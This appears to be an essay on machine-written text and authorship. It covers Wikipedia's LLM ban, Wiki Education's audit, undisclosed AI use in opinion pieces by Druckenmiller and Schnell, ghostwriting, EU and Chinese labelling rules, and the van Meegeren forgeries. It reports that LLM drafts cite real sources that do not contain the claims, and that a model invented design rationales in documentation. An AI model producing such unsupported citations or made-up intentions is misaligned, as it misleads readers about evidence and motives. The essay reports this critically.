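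Some editors want more than accuracy. The veteran editor Barkeep49 told Adair that Wikipedians consider it important that people write their content, and hoped that readers would come to see the advantages of this. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes the ban as protecting a "purely human-written corpus". One practical argument for such a corpus is that companies train LLMs on Wikipedia. If LLMs also write it, an error can pass from a model into an article and then into the next model, whose output seems to confirm it. That would be a reason to limit machine text even if each article were as accurate as a human one, although the argument is weaker if every claim actually comes from an outside source.

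A machine-written article that is accurate and has a good source for every claim still breaks the guideline, although editors may make exceptions to guidelines. In practice, it would probably survive if its author didn't disclose using an LLM. Its style alone couldn't justify sanctions, its citations would support its claims, and even a very high detector score isn't valid grounds for speedy deletion, according to 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*. An author who disclosed using an LLM would be admitting to breaking the rule. The ban therefore treats people who submit good machine-written articles worse if they are honest about it, as the ban at *Philosophy & Public Affairs* does.

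The author could also reword the article by hand, which would satisfy the guideline without making any claim more accurate. Brad West made a similar complaint about the EA Forum's disclosure rule. Rewording may lead people to open the sources, but they can reword an article without opening them.

### How often machine-written articles fail

Wiki Education, a non-profit that teaches students and academics to edit Wikipedia, brings in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors. Its staff ran all 3,078 articles that its participants had created since 2022 through Pangram's detector, which flagged 178, none of them from before ChatGPT's release. About half the staff then spent a month in summer 2025 checking the flagged articles by hand.

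Wiki Education expected to find invented sources, but its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reported in January 2026 that only 7% of the flagged articles had any. The more common problem was harder to see. In more than two-thirds of the flagged articles, plausible sentences cited real sources that looked relevant but didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, this was true of nearly every cited sentence.

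For example, an article might say that a bridge opened in 1932 and cite a real history of the bridge that never mentions the year. The bridge may well have opened then. A failure rate of two-thirds therefore means that readers who checked the sources couldn't tell whether two-thirds of the articles were true, not that those articles were false. This is a serious fault in an encyclopedia whose authors don't offer their own word as evidence.

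Wiki Education didn't run the same check on a matching set of human-written student articles, and students also cite books they haven't read carefully, so these figures could overstate the gap between human and machine articles. The machine-written articles also came from newcomers using chatbots from 2025 or earlier, and Wiki Education warned that its findings might not hold throughout 2026.

So far, people who check such text report progress on facts but much less on citations. *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said in June 2026 that newer models invent things less often but that the problem was still "very, very bad". *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (Wiki Education, 2026) recounts a September panel at which Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, said that current models can produce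 accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to connect a particular claim to a particular source. Oliver Wunsch, an art historian on the panel, said he could always find some way in which his students' flagged text failed the verifiability standard. One bad citation is enough to make a long article fail that test, and many human-written articles would fail it too.

The cleanup volunteers list an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* that shows why these faults are easy to miss. 林 reports that the article's German and French sources existed but were off topic, and that the French one was about a different organism. An editor who checked only that the sources existed would have missed the problem.

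In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model Grok. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared it with Wikipedia and found that much of its text derived from Wikipedia's, although its articles were much longer. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, with dozens of citations to the conspiracy site Infowars and the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront. These citations are evidence of poor sourcing, but they don't measure how often its articles are wrong. They reflect xAI's choices as well as the abilities of LLMs, and a model instructed to avoid those sites might have done better. But Grokipedia isn't a test of how well a machine does without human encyclopedists, because so much of its text came from Wikipedia.

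### The cost of checking

Ross said that Wikipedia's editors used to judge how far to trust newcomers by whether their writing was coherent and showed some knowledge of the subject. Writing about a company in a neutral, encyclopedic tone also took effort, which discouraged people who only wanted to promote it. LLMs write fluently in that tone about anything, so editors can no longer infer much from good prose and have to open the sources, which is slower.

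Suppose that checking one machine-written draft takes 40 minutes, and that 5% of the drafts are acceptable. A volunteer must check 20 drafts, on average, to find one worth keeping. That takes 800 minutes, or 13.3 hours. If half of the drafts are acceptable, finding a good one takes two checks, or 80 minutes. If t is the time that a check takes and p is the share of drafts that are acceptable, then

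checking time per acceptable article = t / p

The table compares the 40-minute check with one that takes four minutes. All of these numbers are illustrative.

| Drafts that are acceptable | Time per acceptable article, 40-minute check | Time per acceptable article, 4-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.3 hours | 80 minutes |
| 25% | 2 hours 40 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 50% | 80 minutes | 8 minutes |
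| 90% | 44 minutes | 4.4 minutes |

Checking drafts ten times faster helps as much as making good drafts ten times more common. A faster way to check what LLMs write could therefore weaken the case for a ban, even if LLMs stopped improving.

Whether 13.3 hours is too long depends on what else the volunteer could do with the time. If they could research and write an acceptable article in five hours, checking machine drafts saves time only if more than about 13% are acceptable (40 minutes divided by 300). With the four-minute check, the threshold falls to 1.3%. In Wiki Education's sample, fewer than a third of the flagged articles passed, so at 40 minutes each, finding a good one would have taken at least two hours, which seems quicker than five hours of writing. But 40 minutes is probably too low an estimate for an article with many citations, because Wiki Education concluded that its staff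 would spend far more time verifying machine-written articles than researching and writing their own.

Better drafts would also make the accepted articles more reliable, since checkers miss some faults and, as with the philosophy papers, fewer bad drafts would get through if fewer were submitted. But one libel can do more harm than several wrong dates, and Wikipedia's information page on large language models warns that machine-written articles may libel living people.

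The formula leaves out volume. If 60 machine-written drafts arrive each day, checking them all takes volunteers 40 hours a day, whether three of the drafts are good or 54. Better drafts yield more good articles for the same work, but they don't reduce the work unless volunteers trust them enough to check only a sample. LLMs can also produce drafts much faster than Wikipedia can recruit volunteers. Even if most machine-written articles were good, the site might still need to limit how many each person submits.

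### A fixed rule or a judgement on each article

A bright-line rule, such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, depends on one simple fact and leaves little to argue about. Some drivers would be safe at 35, but the police don't have to assess everyone's reflexes. Wikipedia's ban similarly excludes some good articles so that editors don't have to investigate every machine-written one. Hannah Clover, a prominent editor, praised the ban to Adair for being simple and clear.

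A simple rule particularly helps newcomers. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's article may be trying to help, and may see no problem because the citations look real. Telling them to verify everything works only if they know how, but anyone can understand an instruction not to paste. Wiki Education gave its participants that instruction, along with training and automatic emails when Pangram flagged their text. In the second half of 2025, 5% of them added machine-written text to live articles, compared with the 25% or so that the organisation had expected from the earlier trend. That projection could easily be too high, and the emails may have mattered more than the rule, but the difference is large.

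Mistakes on Wikipedia can also spread before anyone catches them. Ross said that chatbots pick up new edits quickly, which has made even obscure articles attractive to people who want to influence chatbots' answers. An editor who finds a false claim a week later can remove it from the article but not from the answers people have already received.

The speed limit is easier to enforce than the ban because police can measure speed, while editors usually can't observe who worded a paragraph. Editors can look for signs of LLM use or run a detector, but they are supposed to examine the citations before acting, which is much of the work the ban was meant to save. The ban saves time mainly by deterring people and by ending arguments with those who admit to using an LLM.

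The ban also does not cover every way machine text can get into an encyclopedia. LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia has found more than 30,000 references and footnotes leading to 2,187 French-language news sites that the French outlet Next had identified as largely AI-generated. An editor who summarises one of these sites in their own words follows the rule on wording but may still repeat a claim fabricated by AI. Judging the article by its sources would catch this, whoever wrote it.

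Wiki Education has shown that judging individual articles is possible, at least on its own scale. It treats a flag from Pangram as a reason to look more closely, not as proof. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) describes how staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the person who added it to quote the passage that supports each claim. If they can, Wiki Education considers the text allowable on Wikipedia. In its surveys, 87% of the teachers who had received alerts found them somewhat or very useful.

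This procedure moves most of the work from the checker to the contributor. A contributor may need half an hour to find the right passage in a book, but a checker can compare the quoted passage with a sentence in seconds. The procedure also restores some of the effort that LLMs removed, and the checker can see this effort, unlike the effort of writing prose. Wikipedia could make a similar exception to its ban and accept machine-written text that comes with a supporting quotation for every claim. Contributors could invent quotations, so somebody would still have to compare a few with the originals.

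That approach is less certain to work with large numbers of anonymous contributors. Wiki Education's participants are mostly students with an instructor and a reason to answer emails. An agent like TomWikiAssist could produce quotations as easily as it produces articles. Software may eventually help too. One volunteer has built an AI tool that compares claims with their sources, although Lebleu says it also makes mistakes.

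Given the error rates of 2025, a ban was a reasonable choice for a site run by volunteers. But the guideline bases the ban on how often LLM text breaks other rules, and that reason can go out of date. Repeating Wiki Education's check with current models and a matching set of human-written articles would show whether it has. If the two sets failed about equally often, editors who wanted to keep the ban would have to rely on the number of submissions or the value of a human-written corpus, neither of which is the reason given in the guideline.

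### Two other floods

SocArXiv, an open archive of social science papers, faced a similar problem. In *SocArXiv releases AI policy*, its director, Philip Cohen, explains that it stopped taking new papers about AI in November 2025 to reduce its moderators' workload and have time to write a policy. For about three months it turned away papers that proposed or tested AI models or theorised about AI's future, but accepted some empirical research on AI in society case by case.

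The pause used a paper's subject as a proxy, which was even cruder than using its authorship. A sociologist who had spent two years writing a theory of AI's future without a machine's help would have had to wait, while someone who had a machine write a paper about housing would not. But moderators can see a paper's subject from its title, whereas they can't see whether a person or a machine wrote it.

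The policy that followed is meant to keep out fraudulent research and reduce the volume of LLM-generated work without spending too much time on each paper. Cohen says that the moderators insist on human judgement, won't defer to automated systems and won't enter a technological arms race. They also don't promise perfect consistency. Relying on human judgement protects authors from a detector's mistakes, but it also gives up one of the few easy ways to decide which papers need a closer look. Cohen mentions that authors can take machine-written papers to aiXiv, an archive that accepts them, so papers that SocArXiv rejects can still reach readers.

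The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which pays for stories and accepts submissions from anyone, had to act much earlier and with fewer options. In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, it received about 500 machine-written stories and about 700 others. Its editor, Neil Clarke, banned the people who sent the machine-written ones, but more kept arriving, and he closed submissions on February 20. Many of the senders seemed to come from outside the science-fiction community, drawn by advice on making quick money with ChatGPT.

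Clarke found the machine-written stories bad and usually easy to recognise, so he wasn't rejecting good fiction because of who wrote it. His problem was how many stories arrived. A submission fee might have reduced the number, but he didn't want to shut out writers who couldn't pay. When he closed submissions, writers who had never used ChatGPT also had to wait until the magazine reopened them the following month.

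## Newspaper opinion pieces and the European labelling rule

In August 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* defended a contributor who had used AI to write an opinion piece. Newspapers often run opinion pieces because of who signed them, so machine-written work might seem more out of place there than in a science-fiction magazine, which can print a good story by an unknown writer.

### The Druckenmiller article

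On Monday 24 August the Journal published "Let the Bond Market Speak" by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller. It criticised the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, for intervening in the bond market to hold down government borrowing costs. The criticism was news in itself because the two men once worked together under the investor George Soros, and people sometimes call Druckenmiller Bessent's mentor.

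Readers soon noticed phrases that sounded like an LLM's, such as "This wasn't liquidity management, it was price management", and Pangram's detector scored the article as 100% AI. According to NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, Druckenmiller said the next day that "of course" he had used AI, as he would use a calculator for maths. He denied that it had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. He didn't see why his use of AI was relevant, saying "My name is on the piece. It's my message."

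Paul Gigot, who edits the Journal's opinion pages, said that what counts is whether the argument is the contributor's own and whether the contributor has "the standing and credibility to make it". Outside contributors aren't professional writers, and many already employ speechwriters. Gigot is stricter with his staff. *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026) quotes a column in which he forbids them to let AI draft anything, because readers need to know that the ideas and prose are the writer's own. Gigot adds that half the fun of reading one columnist, Holman Jenkins, is his idiosyncratic style.

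Nover (2026) reports in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* that the Journal didn't tell its readers about the AI, even after Druckenmiller had confirmed using it. According to To Vima's summary of Gigot's column, he doubts that disclosure would work, since editors might have to interrogate every contributor about how they had used a chatbot. That is a fair worry about other contributors, but Druckenmiller had already confirmed his use in public, so the Journal could have disclosed it in one sentence under his article.

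That month, the *Financial Times* attached a note to a column on tariffs by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann, stating that he had used AI to shorten a draft and that the paper's code prohibits AI in the writing process. The Journal's readers had to learn from other outlets about AI use that had apparently gone much further.

The tech investor Jason Calacanis called the lack of disclosure "unforgivable" and argued that a piece isn't worth publishing if its author can't be bothered to write it. But the effort spent writing is a poor guide here, because any value in Druckenmiller's opinion comes from his decades of trading. The podcast host Joe Weisenthal said that the only sustainable question in the long run is whether the writing is good or bad. Many readers in finance seem to have judged the article this way, since Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex*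 (2026) found that they paid more attention to its substance than to its style.

### Semafor's count and the Dartmouth provost

Two days after the article appeared, the news site Semafor published a check of 310 guest pieces from the previous month in the Journal, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. In *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, Albergotti (2026) reports that Pangram labelled ten of them as AI, meaning at least 80% of the text, and another 40 as partly AI. Pangram found no sign of AI in the other 260, or 84%.

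Pangram puts its false-alarm rate at 0.01%. At that rate, 310 human-written pieces would produce 0.03 false alarms on average, so the ten are unlikely to be false alarms if that figure is right. The 40 are less certain, because detectors do worse on text that a person and a model produced together. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) also used Pangram, and some of its authors are Pangram staff. It found that, in the same three newspapers, opinion pieces were 6.4 times more likely than news articles to contain AI text.

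Two of the three papers forbid guest writers from using AI to write their pieces. The Times bars AI from "developing and drafting guest essays", yet the AI detector Pangram flagged one of its guest essays as AI-written and 11 more as partly AI-written. The Post makes guest writers confirm that they haven't used AI to create or manipulate their submission, but Pangram flagged 17 of its pieces as at least partly AI-written.

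One of those 17 was by Santiago Schnell, then provost of Dartmouth College. In his 9 August column on cheating with AI, he argued that a degree should distinguish what students can do on their own from what they can do with AI. Pangram scored the column as 100% AI. Schnell replied that he had based it on his own thinking, then used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. He added that the Post had edited it several times, and that there was evidence of detectors being biased against non-native English speakers like him.

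Student journalists then tested Schnell's other work from 2026. The Dartmouth's *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (2026) gives a median score of 96% AI. In an email that Pangram scored as 100% AI, Schnell told the students that he developed the ideas, prepared the drafts and took responsibility for the final text.

Dartmouth's president asked a committee of five to investigate. Its members read Schnell's conversations with Claude on the college's account and did not use a detector. The conversations show, for instance, that he had asked Claude to correct the files of a chemistry paper. He later told the journal about his use of ChatGPT but not of Claude. According to Dartmouth's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026), he had used AI to "meaningfully alter his writing", had clearly violated a national newspaper's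 policy by not disclosing it, and "was not forthcoming". Dartmouth's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026) announced his resignation on 28 October.

Chua objects that people base accusations on detectors they don't fully understand, and that the accused can't rebut them. The committee's approach partly addresses her objection. Pangram gave people a reason to look, but the findings rest on records that Schnell could have explained or added to. The committee says he didn't hand over the logs of his personal accounts.

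In September, before Schnell resigned, Dhawan (2026) argued in *AI writing is A-ok if you're a billionaire* that AI writing can end the career of anyone who isn't a billionaire. Schnell's case seems to support her argument, but he and Druckenmiller differed in more than wealth. Druckenmiller had broken no Journal rule and admitted what he had done when a reporter asked. Schnell had written for a paper that prohibited AI writing, and the committee found his account of his AI use less than candid. Still, Gigot's test favours the famous, because a nurse with an equally good argument about bonds would have no "standing" to make up for her AI-written prose.

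### An argument and a signature

People can fairly call Schnell a hypocrite, but that doesn't weaken his argument about degrees. As a provost whose own output mixed the two kinds of work, he might even be an example of the problem he described.

The Dutch software developer Bert Hubert made the general point in September, after seeing people dismiss readable articles because Pangram had flagged them. In *So yeah it was written using AI*, Hubert (2026) accepts that readers may ignore such an article or attack its author for using AI, but says they can't call its premise wrong *because* AI helped to write it. He says he hates the origins and consequences of generative AI more than almost anyone, and he chooses not to accept AI-written code for his own software, but he doesn't treat that choice as a rebuttal of anyone's point.

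He is right, because the inference he rejects is the genetic fallacy, but his rule still allows suspicion. In *Show Us the Prompts*, Boudry (2026) describes a speech that the rector of his university prepared with ChatGPT's help. Three of its four quotations were invented. Anyone who knew how she had prepared the speech had good reason to check the quotations, but only checking could show that they were false.

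Readers also learn from an opinion piece what its author thinks, which Hubert's rule doesn't cover. Druckenmiller argues that governments always lose when they defend prices against fundamentals, and an economist can test that against past interventions without knowing who wrote it. But nobody can confirm from the text alone that Druckenmiller himself thinks Bessent is making a mistake, or that the reasons given are his. If a student had published the same words, the argument would have been just as strong, but Wall Street would probably have ignored it.

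Druckenmiller can vouch for his conclusion by signing the article, but it is harder for him to vouch for his reasons that way. Suppose an investor tells a model only that a policy will fail, and the model generates four reasons. He finds them convincing and signs the article. He may now sincerely hold the view for those reasons, but he held it before he read them. A trader who wants to know what the investor learned from 40 years in the market will instead read reasons a model generated to sound persuasive.

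Nothing suggests that Druckenmiller worked this way, and Gigot says the ideas were Druckenmiller's. But Gigot's standard would allow it, because an author can stand behind an argument without having relied on it.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) does not use an LLM to write text that expresses opinions or uses the word "I". He lets models draft documentation for his software, but he deletes any statement that a feature is "designed to" make the code easier to maintain, because the model has made up that rationale. The feature may well have that effect, but the statement is misleading because it reports an intention that nobody had.

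Willison could instead read each sentence and keep those he agreed with, as Druckenmiller apparently did. That would ensure that he believed what he published, but not that he was giving his own reasons. The stricter rule is easy for a fluent writer to follow, but it would be harder for an expert who writes badly, and readers might lose a useful opinion.

### The comparison with ghostwriting

Gigot asks how different using AI on an essay is from having a speechwriter write it. He suspects that Druckenmiller's staff helped with his earlier articles. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) notes that junior staff and public relations firms have long written articles for prominent people. If readers accept that, objecting to a machine ghostwriter seems arbitrary.

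The comparison applies well to the argument, because a case against bond buybacks is equally sound whether an employee or a model words it. It also applies, up to a point, to the signature, because in both cases the signatory can read the text, change it or refuse to publish it.

Richard Tofel, who writes a newsletter about the news business, thinks the case for disclosure is weaker for articles by presidents and chief executives, because readers roughly understand how those are written. He takes the same view when AI does the writing, though he wants editors to know who or what wrote the article and to make sure that the signatory stands behind every word. His reasoning is less applicable to a professor writing about university teaching, because most readers would assume that the professor wrote the article.

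A human ghostwriter also usually has to find out what the client thinks. The Lamp's *The A.I. Mind Meld* recalls Barack Obama's speechwriter Ben Rhodes, who knew the president's mind so well that he sometimes couldn't tell "where I begin and Obama ends". It draws a parallel with people who habitually write with LLMs. But Rhodes spent years learning what Obama thought, whereas LLM users can easily adjust to the model instead, reading a fluent draft and deciding that it is what they meant. A careful user can avoid this by giving the model detailed notes, and a lazy client can sign whatever a public relations firm sends over. The difference is therefore one of degree, but it affects how much a signed article reveals about the person who signed it.

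Machines are also much cheaper than ghostwriters. This benefits a nurse or a shopkeeper, who can now get the kind of help that used to require a staff, but editors can also expect many more articles from people who have put little thought into them. Gigot concedes that the episode may tempt some writers to submit low-effort work, which he says his team will try to reject. The media historian Michael Socolow fears that the Journal is making its opinion section "fungible", so that one piece could replace another. If hundreds of contributors use the same few models, their articles may well start to sound more alike than the work of hundreds of ghostwriters does.

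The media critic Dan Kennedy accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. In *AI commentaries are an abomination*, Kennedy (2026) would require newspapers to disclose both human and AI ghostwriters. He thinks readers should take an argument less seriously if a chief executive couldn't be bothered to write it. That is the mistake Hubert warns against if the claim is about the argument, though it is more reasonable as a claim about how much the executive cares. Kennedy's main point doesn't depend on that claim. Saying that AI is no worse than ghostwriting defends AI only if undisclosed ghostwriting is acceptable, and newspapers may simply have got used to it.

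Kennedy makes an exception for speeches, because a politician who has to deliver the words will probably engage with them more. He also wonders why Joe Biden could use his speechwriters' words in his first presidential campaign, when using those of the British politician Neil Kinnock drove Biden out of the race. A likely answer is that speechwriters agree to give their words away and Kinnock hadn't. An LLM is more like the speechwriter in this respect. The complaint against Druckenmiller is therefore that readers may have formed a false picture of where his words came from, not that he took them from somebody with a claim to them.

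Schnell also defended himself by telling the student journalists that he was "fully responsible for any text under my signature". The Floating Continent's *Credit Where Credit is Due* (2026) replies that taking responsibility for a text doesn't make someone its author. Programmers write in languages that people can read, and software called a compiler translates their work into instructions for the processor. They are responsible for the finished program, but nobody claims to have authored the compiler's output. Recording which part came from the compiler also makes mistakes easier to trace. The analogy isn't perfect, because a person's instructions determine much less of the result with an LLM than with a compiler, but this makes it even harder to see how responsibility alone could earn Schnell the credit.

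### What a writer may delegate

Van Oosterum's principle that writers may ask an LLM to do whatever they may ask of a person generalizes the comparison with ghostwriting. Under it, Druckenmiller could use a model if he may use an employee, and would have to disclose the model if he ought to disclose the employee. The principle would count against the Post's rule if the paper lets a colleague rework a guest writer's paragraph but forbids ChatGPT to do the same.

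Weinberg tries to make the principle more precise. He drops "asking", since the issue is who performs a task. He is also tempted to drop "other things equal", because people disagree about whether other things are equal. In his version, a writer may have an AI perform a writing task if and only if a writer may have a human perform it. He doesn't think it matters that humans and machines have different abilities, because the principle concerns what writers may do, not what they must do.

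The "only if" condition is too strict. Making a human assistant rewrite a paragraph 60 times overnight without pay would be wrong, but having a model do it isn't obviously wrong. Limits on what people may ask of assistants also apply to models when they protect readers, but limits that protect the assistants don't, unless machines have interests that need protecting.

The "if" has problems too. One columnist who asks a friend to draft a letter to the editor does no harm. But if 10,000 people each have a model draft one, as the principle allows, the editor can't find the letters from people who have something to say. Confidentiality is another problem, since showing an unpublished interview to a trusted colleague is different from uploading it to a company's servers. A defender could reply that other things aren't equal in these cases, but then whether the principle applies depends mostly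 on what counts as "equal".

Another objection is that the principle sorts *tasks*, when what counts may be how a writer delegates them. Mühlhoff's *New open-access article* (2026) classifies LLM use by judgement and epistemic control, from delegation to "moral abdication". Suppose two columnists each ask a model to suggest cuts. One considers every suggestion and rejects half, while the other accepts them all unread. Van Oosterum's principle allows both requests, although only the first columnist has exercised any judgement. Van Oosterum also insists that authors remain responsible for errors, which gives the second columnist a reason to be careful but doesn't help readers until someone finds an error.

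Chua would start from what readers want. When they value the words as well as the ideas, as in fiction or feature writing, they want to know that the person they are rewarding put those words together. When they want only ideas, she thinks they don't care who wrote the words, and she points out that Reuters, AP and Bloomberg were adding machine-generated text to bylined stories before LLMs existed. This explains Gigot's two rules fairly well, since readers enjoy Jenkins partly for his style but don't read Druckenmiller for his. But readers of an investor's article also want to know that the judgement is his, and they may want this even if he writes badly.

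One way to help them is to say more than yes or no. Brewster (2026), in *Stop asking writers if they used AI. Just ask them how much*, proposes that writers label their own work on this scale:

| Label | What AI did |
|---|---|
| H5 Human | Nothing beyond spellcheck |
| H4 Assisted | Research, headline ideas or grammar fixes, but no rewritten sentences |
| H3 Polished | Rewrote parts of the author's full draft |
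| H2 Co-written | Went back and forth with the author, who supplied the argument and did a real edit |
| H1 Ghostwritten | Wrote the first full draft from the author's notes, interviews or reporting |
| H0 A.I. Slop | Wrote the piece from a prompt alone, with light edits at most |

Hausmann's column would be H3, because AI condensed an existing draft. Druckenmiller's could be H2 or H1, depending on who produced the first draft, and using the scale would at least have required him to disclose that. Brewster thinks honest labels would protect writers, because readers would already know how they had used AI.

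The scale depends on self-reporting, which worked badly on the EA Forum. Schnell's first account of his column would have put it around H3, while Pangram's score suggests H1 or lower. The bottom level's name, "slop", makes self-reporting even less reliable. It judges quality, though the scale is supposed to describe provenance, and few authors would choose it even for a good piece. The scale also omits whether anybody checked the facts, which may be more useful to know about a piece on bond yields than who drafted it.

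### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

European law puts checking first. Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. Its fourth paragraph covers text that someone has used AI to generate or manipulate and has published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Whoever used the AI must disclose this clearly, unless both of these conditions hold:

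1. The text has undergone human review or editorial control.
2. A person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

There is a separate exception for uses that the law authorises in fighting crime.

Detailed guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued on 20 July explain these terms. "Informing" includes communicating opinions as well as facts, and "public interest" covers politics, health, finance, science and culture wherever they may be a subject of public debate. A human reviewer must know the subject, examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. Correcting the spelling doesn't count, nor does a quick approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the content. If an AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies. The examples in the guidelines include these:

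| AI-generated text | Must it carry a label? |
|---|---|
| Summary of a news article about a town council's decision, with no human review | Yes |
| Summary of an article that the editor-in-chief has controlled and the publisher is responsible for | No |
| Articles that another AI reviews and a person checks only for grammar | Yes |
| Self-published book on climate change that nobody competent has reviewed | Yes |
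| Translation of a person's article, reviewed by a person | No |
| Fantasy novel | No, because it isn't meant to inform the public |

The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June. According to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*, the Commission and the European AI Board have accepted that organisations can show compliance by following the code. Those that don't sign it can show compliance by other adequate means. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* reports that further duties to mark AI output began on 2 December, four months after the Commission's date for the rule on text.

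A news site that posts the machine's bus-fare article unread has to label it, even though every figure is correct. The exception lets the site drop the label once an editor has checked the article against the council's accounts and the publisher takes responsibility for it. The reporter's article never needs a label, even if nobody checks it. The law therefore treats machine authorship as a reason to make sure somebody has checked the article, but doesn't always give readers a right to know about it.

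Editorial responsibility is similar to having a guarantor, but it demands less of any individual. Schuklenk wants a guarantor to be able to explain the argument, whereas editorial responsibility doesn't require this of anyone in particular. A publishing company can hold that responsibility and give its contact details in the website's terms and conditions, so the public knows whom to complain to or sue.

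The exception also does nothing to ensure that an opinion piece gives its author's own reasons. Druckenmiller's article wouldn't have needed a label if a European newspaper had published it after a thorough review. An editor can check his figures on bond yields, but that doesn't establish which reasons persuaded him. At most, European readers can conclude from a missing label that either a human wrote the text or somebody claims to have reviewed it.

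The law is stricter about deepfakes, meaning AI-made images, audio or video that could pass as real. An editor's approval doesn't remove the duty to disclose them, and they must be disclosed in some suitable way even in an obviously artistic film. The difference makes sense because an editor can check a machine's sentence about a flood and vouch for it, but checking can't make a generated picture a record of the flood. A generated first-person account of the flood is more like the picture, yet Article 50(4) treats it like any other text.

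Enforcement may be hard, because an article can look the same whether or not anyone really reviewed it. An editor who approves 200 machine-written articles in a morning can't have checked their facts, but a reader who sees only one of them won't know. National authorities would have to look into how the publisher works. The rule does give publishers a useful choice, since they can pay somebody to check the articles and so avoid a label they think will put readers off. But some may save the money and falsely claim that the articles were checked.

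China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, depend much more on what produced the content. Services that generate content must embed a hidden mark in the file's data and, for many kinds of output, including text, add a notice that users can see. Platforms must check for hidden marks and label the content that carries them, and people who post generated content must declare it. Users can ask a service for a copy without the visible notice, but they are then responsible for labelling it. The measures have no general exception for text that an editor has reviewed. Someone who posts the machine's bus-fare article on a Chinese platform must therefore declare it even after checking every figure, and the label won't show that anyone checked.

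## Forged paintings and identical texts

Philosophers of art have long argued about whether learning who made something should change anyone's opinion of it. The debate began well before editors argued about labels for machine-written articles. The philosophers' usual example was a Dutch forger whose most famous picture looked the same after he confessed as it had when experts praised it. Literary critics had a similar argument about whether readers of a poem need to know what its author meant. Both arguments apply to two articles with identical text, although most of these writers weren't thinking about machines.

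### Van Meegeren's Vermeers

In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius examined a painting of Christ at supper with his disciples at Emmaus. He called it "every inch a Vermeer" and announced that it was the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer, the 17th-century Dutch painter. A society of art lovers bought it for 520,000 guilders and gave it to a museum in Rotterdam. In 1938 it hung in an exhibition with 450 Dutch old masters, and one reviewer called it the spiritual centre of the show.

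The painter was in fact Han van Meegeren, a living Dutchman whose own work critics had dismissed. He used a 17th-century canvas and badger-hair brushes, and ground his own pigments. He mixed Bakelite, an early plastic, into the paint so that baking made it as hard as paint that had dried for 300 years. He later sold more "Vermeers", one of which reached the Nazi leader Hermann Göring.

In May 1945 investigators traced Göring's picture to van Meegeren and arrested him for selling a national treasure to the enemy. According to a 1950 account in the New Statesman (2021), he spent six weeks in jail before saying that he had painted it himself, along with five other Vermeers and two De Hooghs. Nobody believed him, so he painted a new picture to demonstrate his methods. Chemists then found Bakelite in the earlier ones. One expert still insisted in 1951 that *Emmaus* was genuine, but later tests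 on the lead in the paint confirmed that it was a forgery.

The confession changed what people would pay. A collector had paid 1.6 million guilders for a *Last Supper* he believed was Vermeer's. In 1950 another *Last Supper* by van Meegeren sold from his estate for 2,300 guilders. But prices depend on rarity as well as merit, and there are fewer than 40 known Vermeers, so the lower price doesn't show that anyone had been wrong about how the pictures looked.

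In *Artistic Crimes*, the philosopher Dutton recounts that van Meegeren originally meant to expose himself as soon as the critics praised a fake, but found forgery too profitable to do so. Exposure would have forced the critics to admit either that they were bad judges of painting or that he was as great as Vermeer. The plan was clever because anyone who thinks that only the look of a painting matters has to choose one of those answers.

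### What the confession changed

Alfred Lessing thought critics who had admired *Emmaus* should have kept admiring it. In "What Is Wrong with a Forgery?" (1965), he argued that being a forgery is not an aesthetic defect. Van Meegeren's authorship, like the painting's price or the artist's age when he painted it, is a fact that viewers can't see in the picture. Someone who found the picture moving but thought it worthless after reading about the forgery was probably never responding to the picture. The writer Arthur Koestler was similarly scornful of people who prize an original drawing but have no interest in a reproduction they couldn't tell from it.

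Lessing still faulted *Emmaus* for lacking originality, because van Meegeren had repeated a way of painting that Vermeer worked out three centuries earlier. Lessing treated this as a fact about the picture's place in the history of art, separate from its beauty. Readers of articles usually count originality as part of quality, and they too need to know what came before to judge it. But knowing when a work was made is enough for that comparison. Once viewers know that *Emmaus* dates from the 1930s, learning van Meegeren's name doesn't make it any less original.

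Nelson Goodman doubted that people can separate how a picture looks from what they know about it. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) counts his book *Languages of Art* (1968) as part of a turning point in the field. In the book, he imagines Rembrandt's *Lucretia* next to a forgery that a viewer can't distinguish from it by looking, though a laboratory has established which is which. Goodman thinks this knowledge already makes an aesthetic difference to the viewer, because it is evidence of a difference they may learn to see. It gives them a reason to examine the two pictures differently, and looking at them today is practice for telling them apart later.

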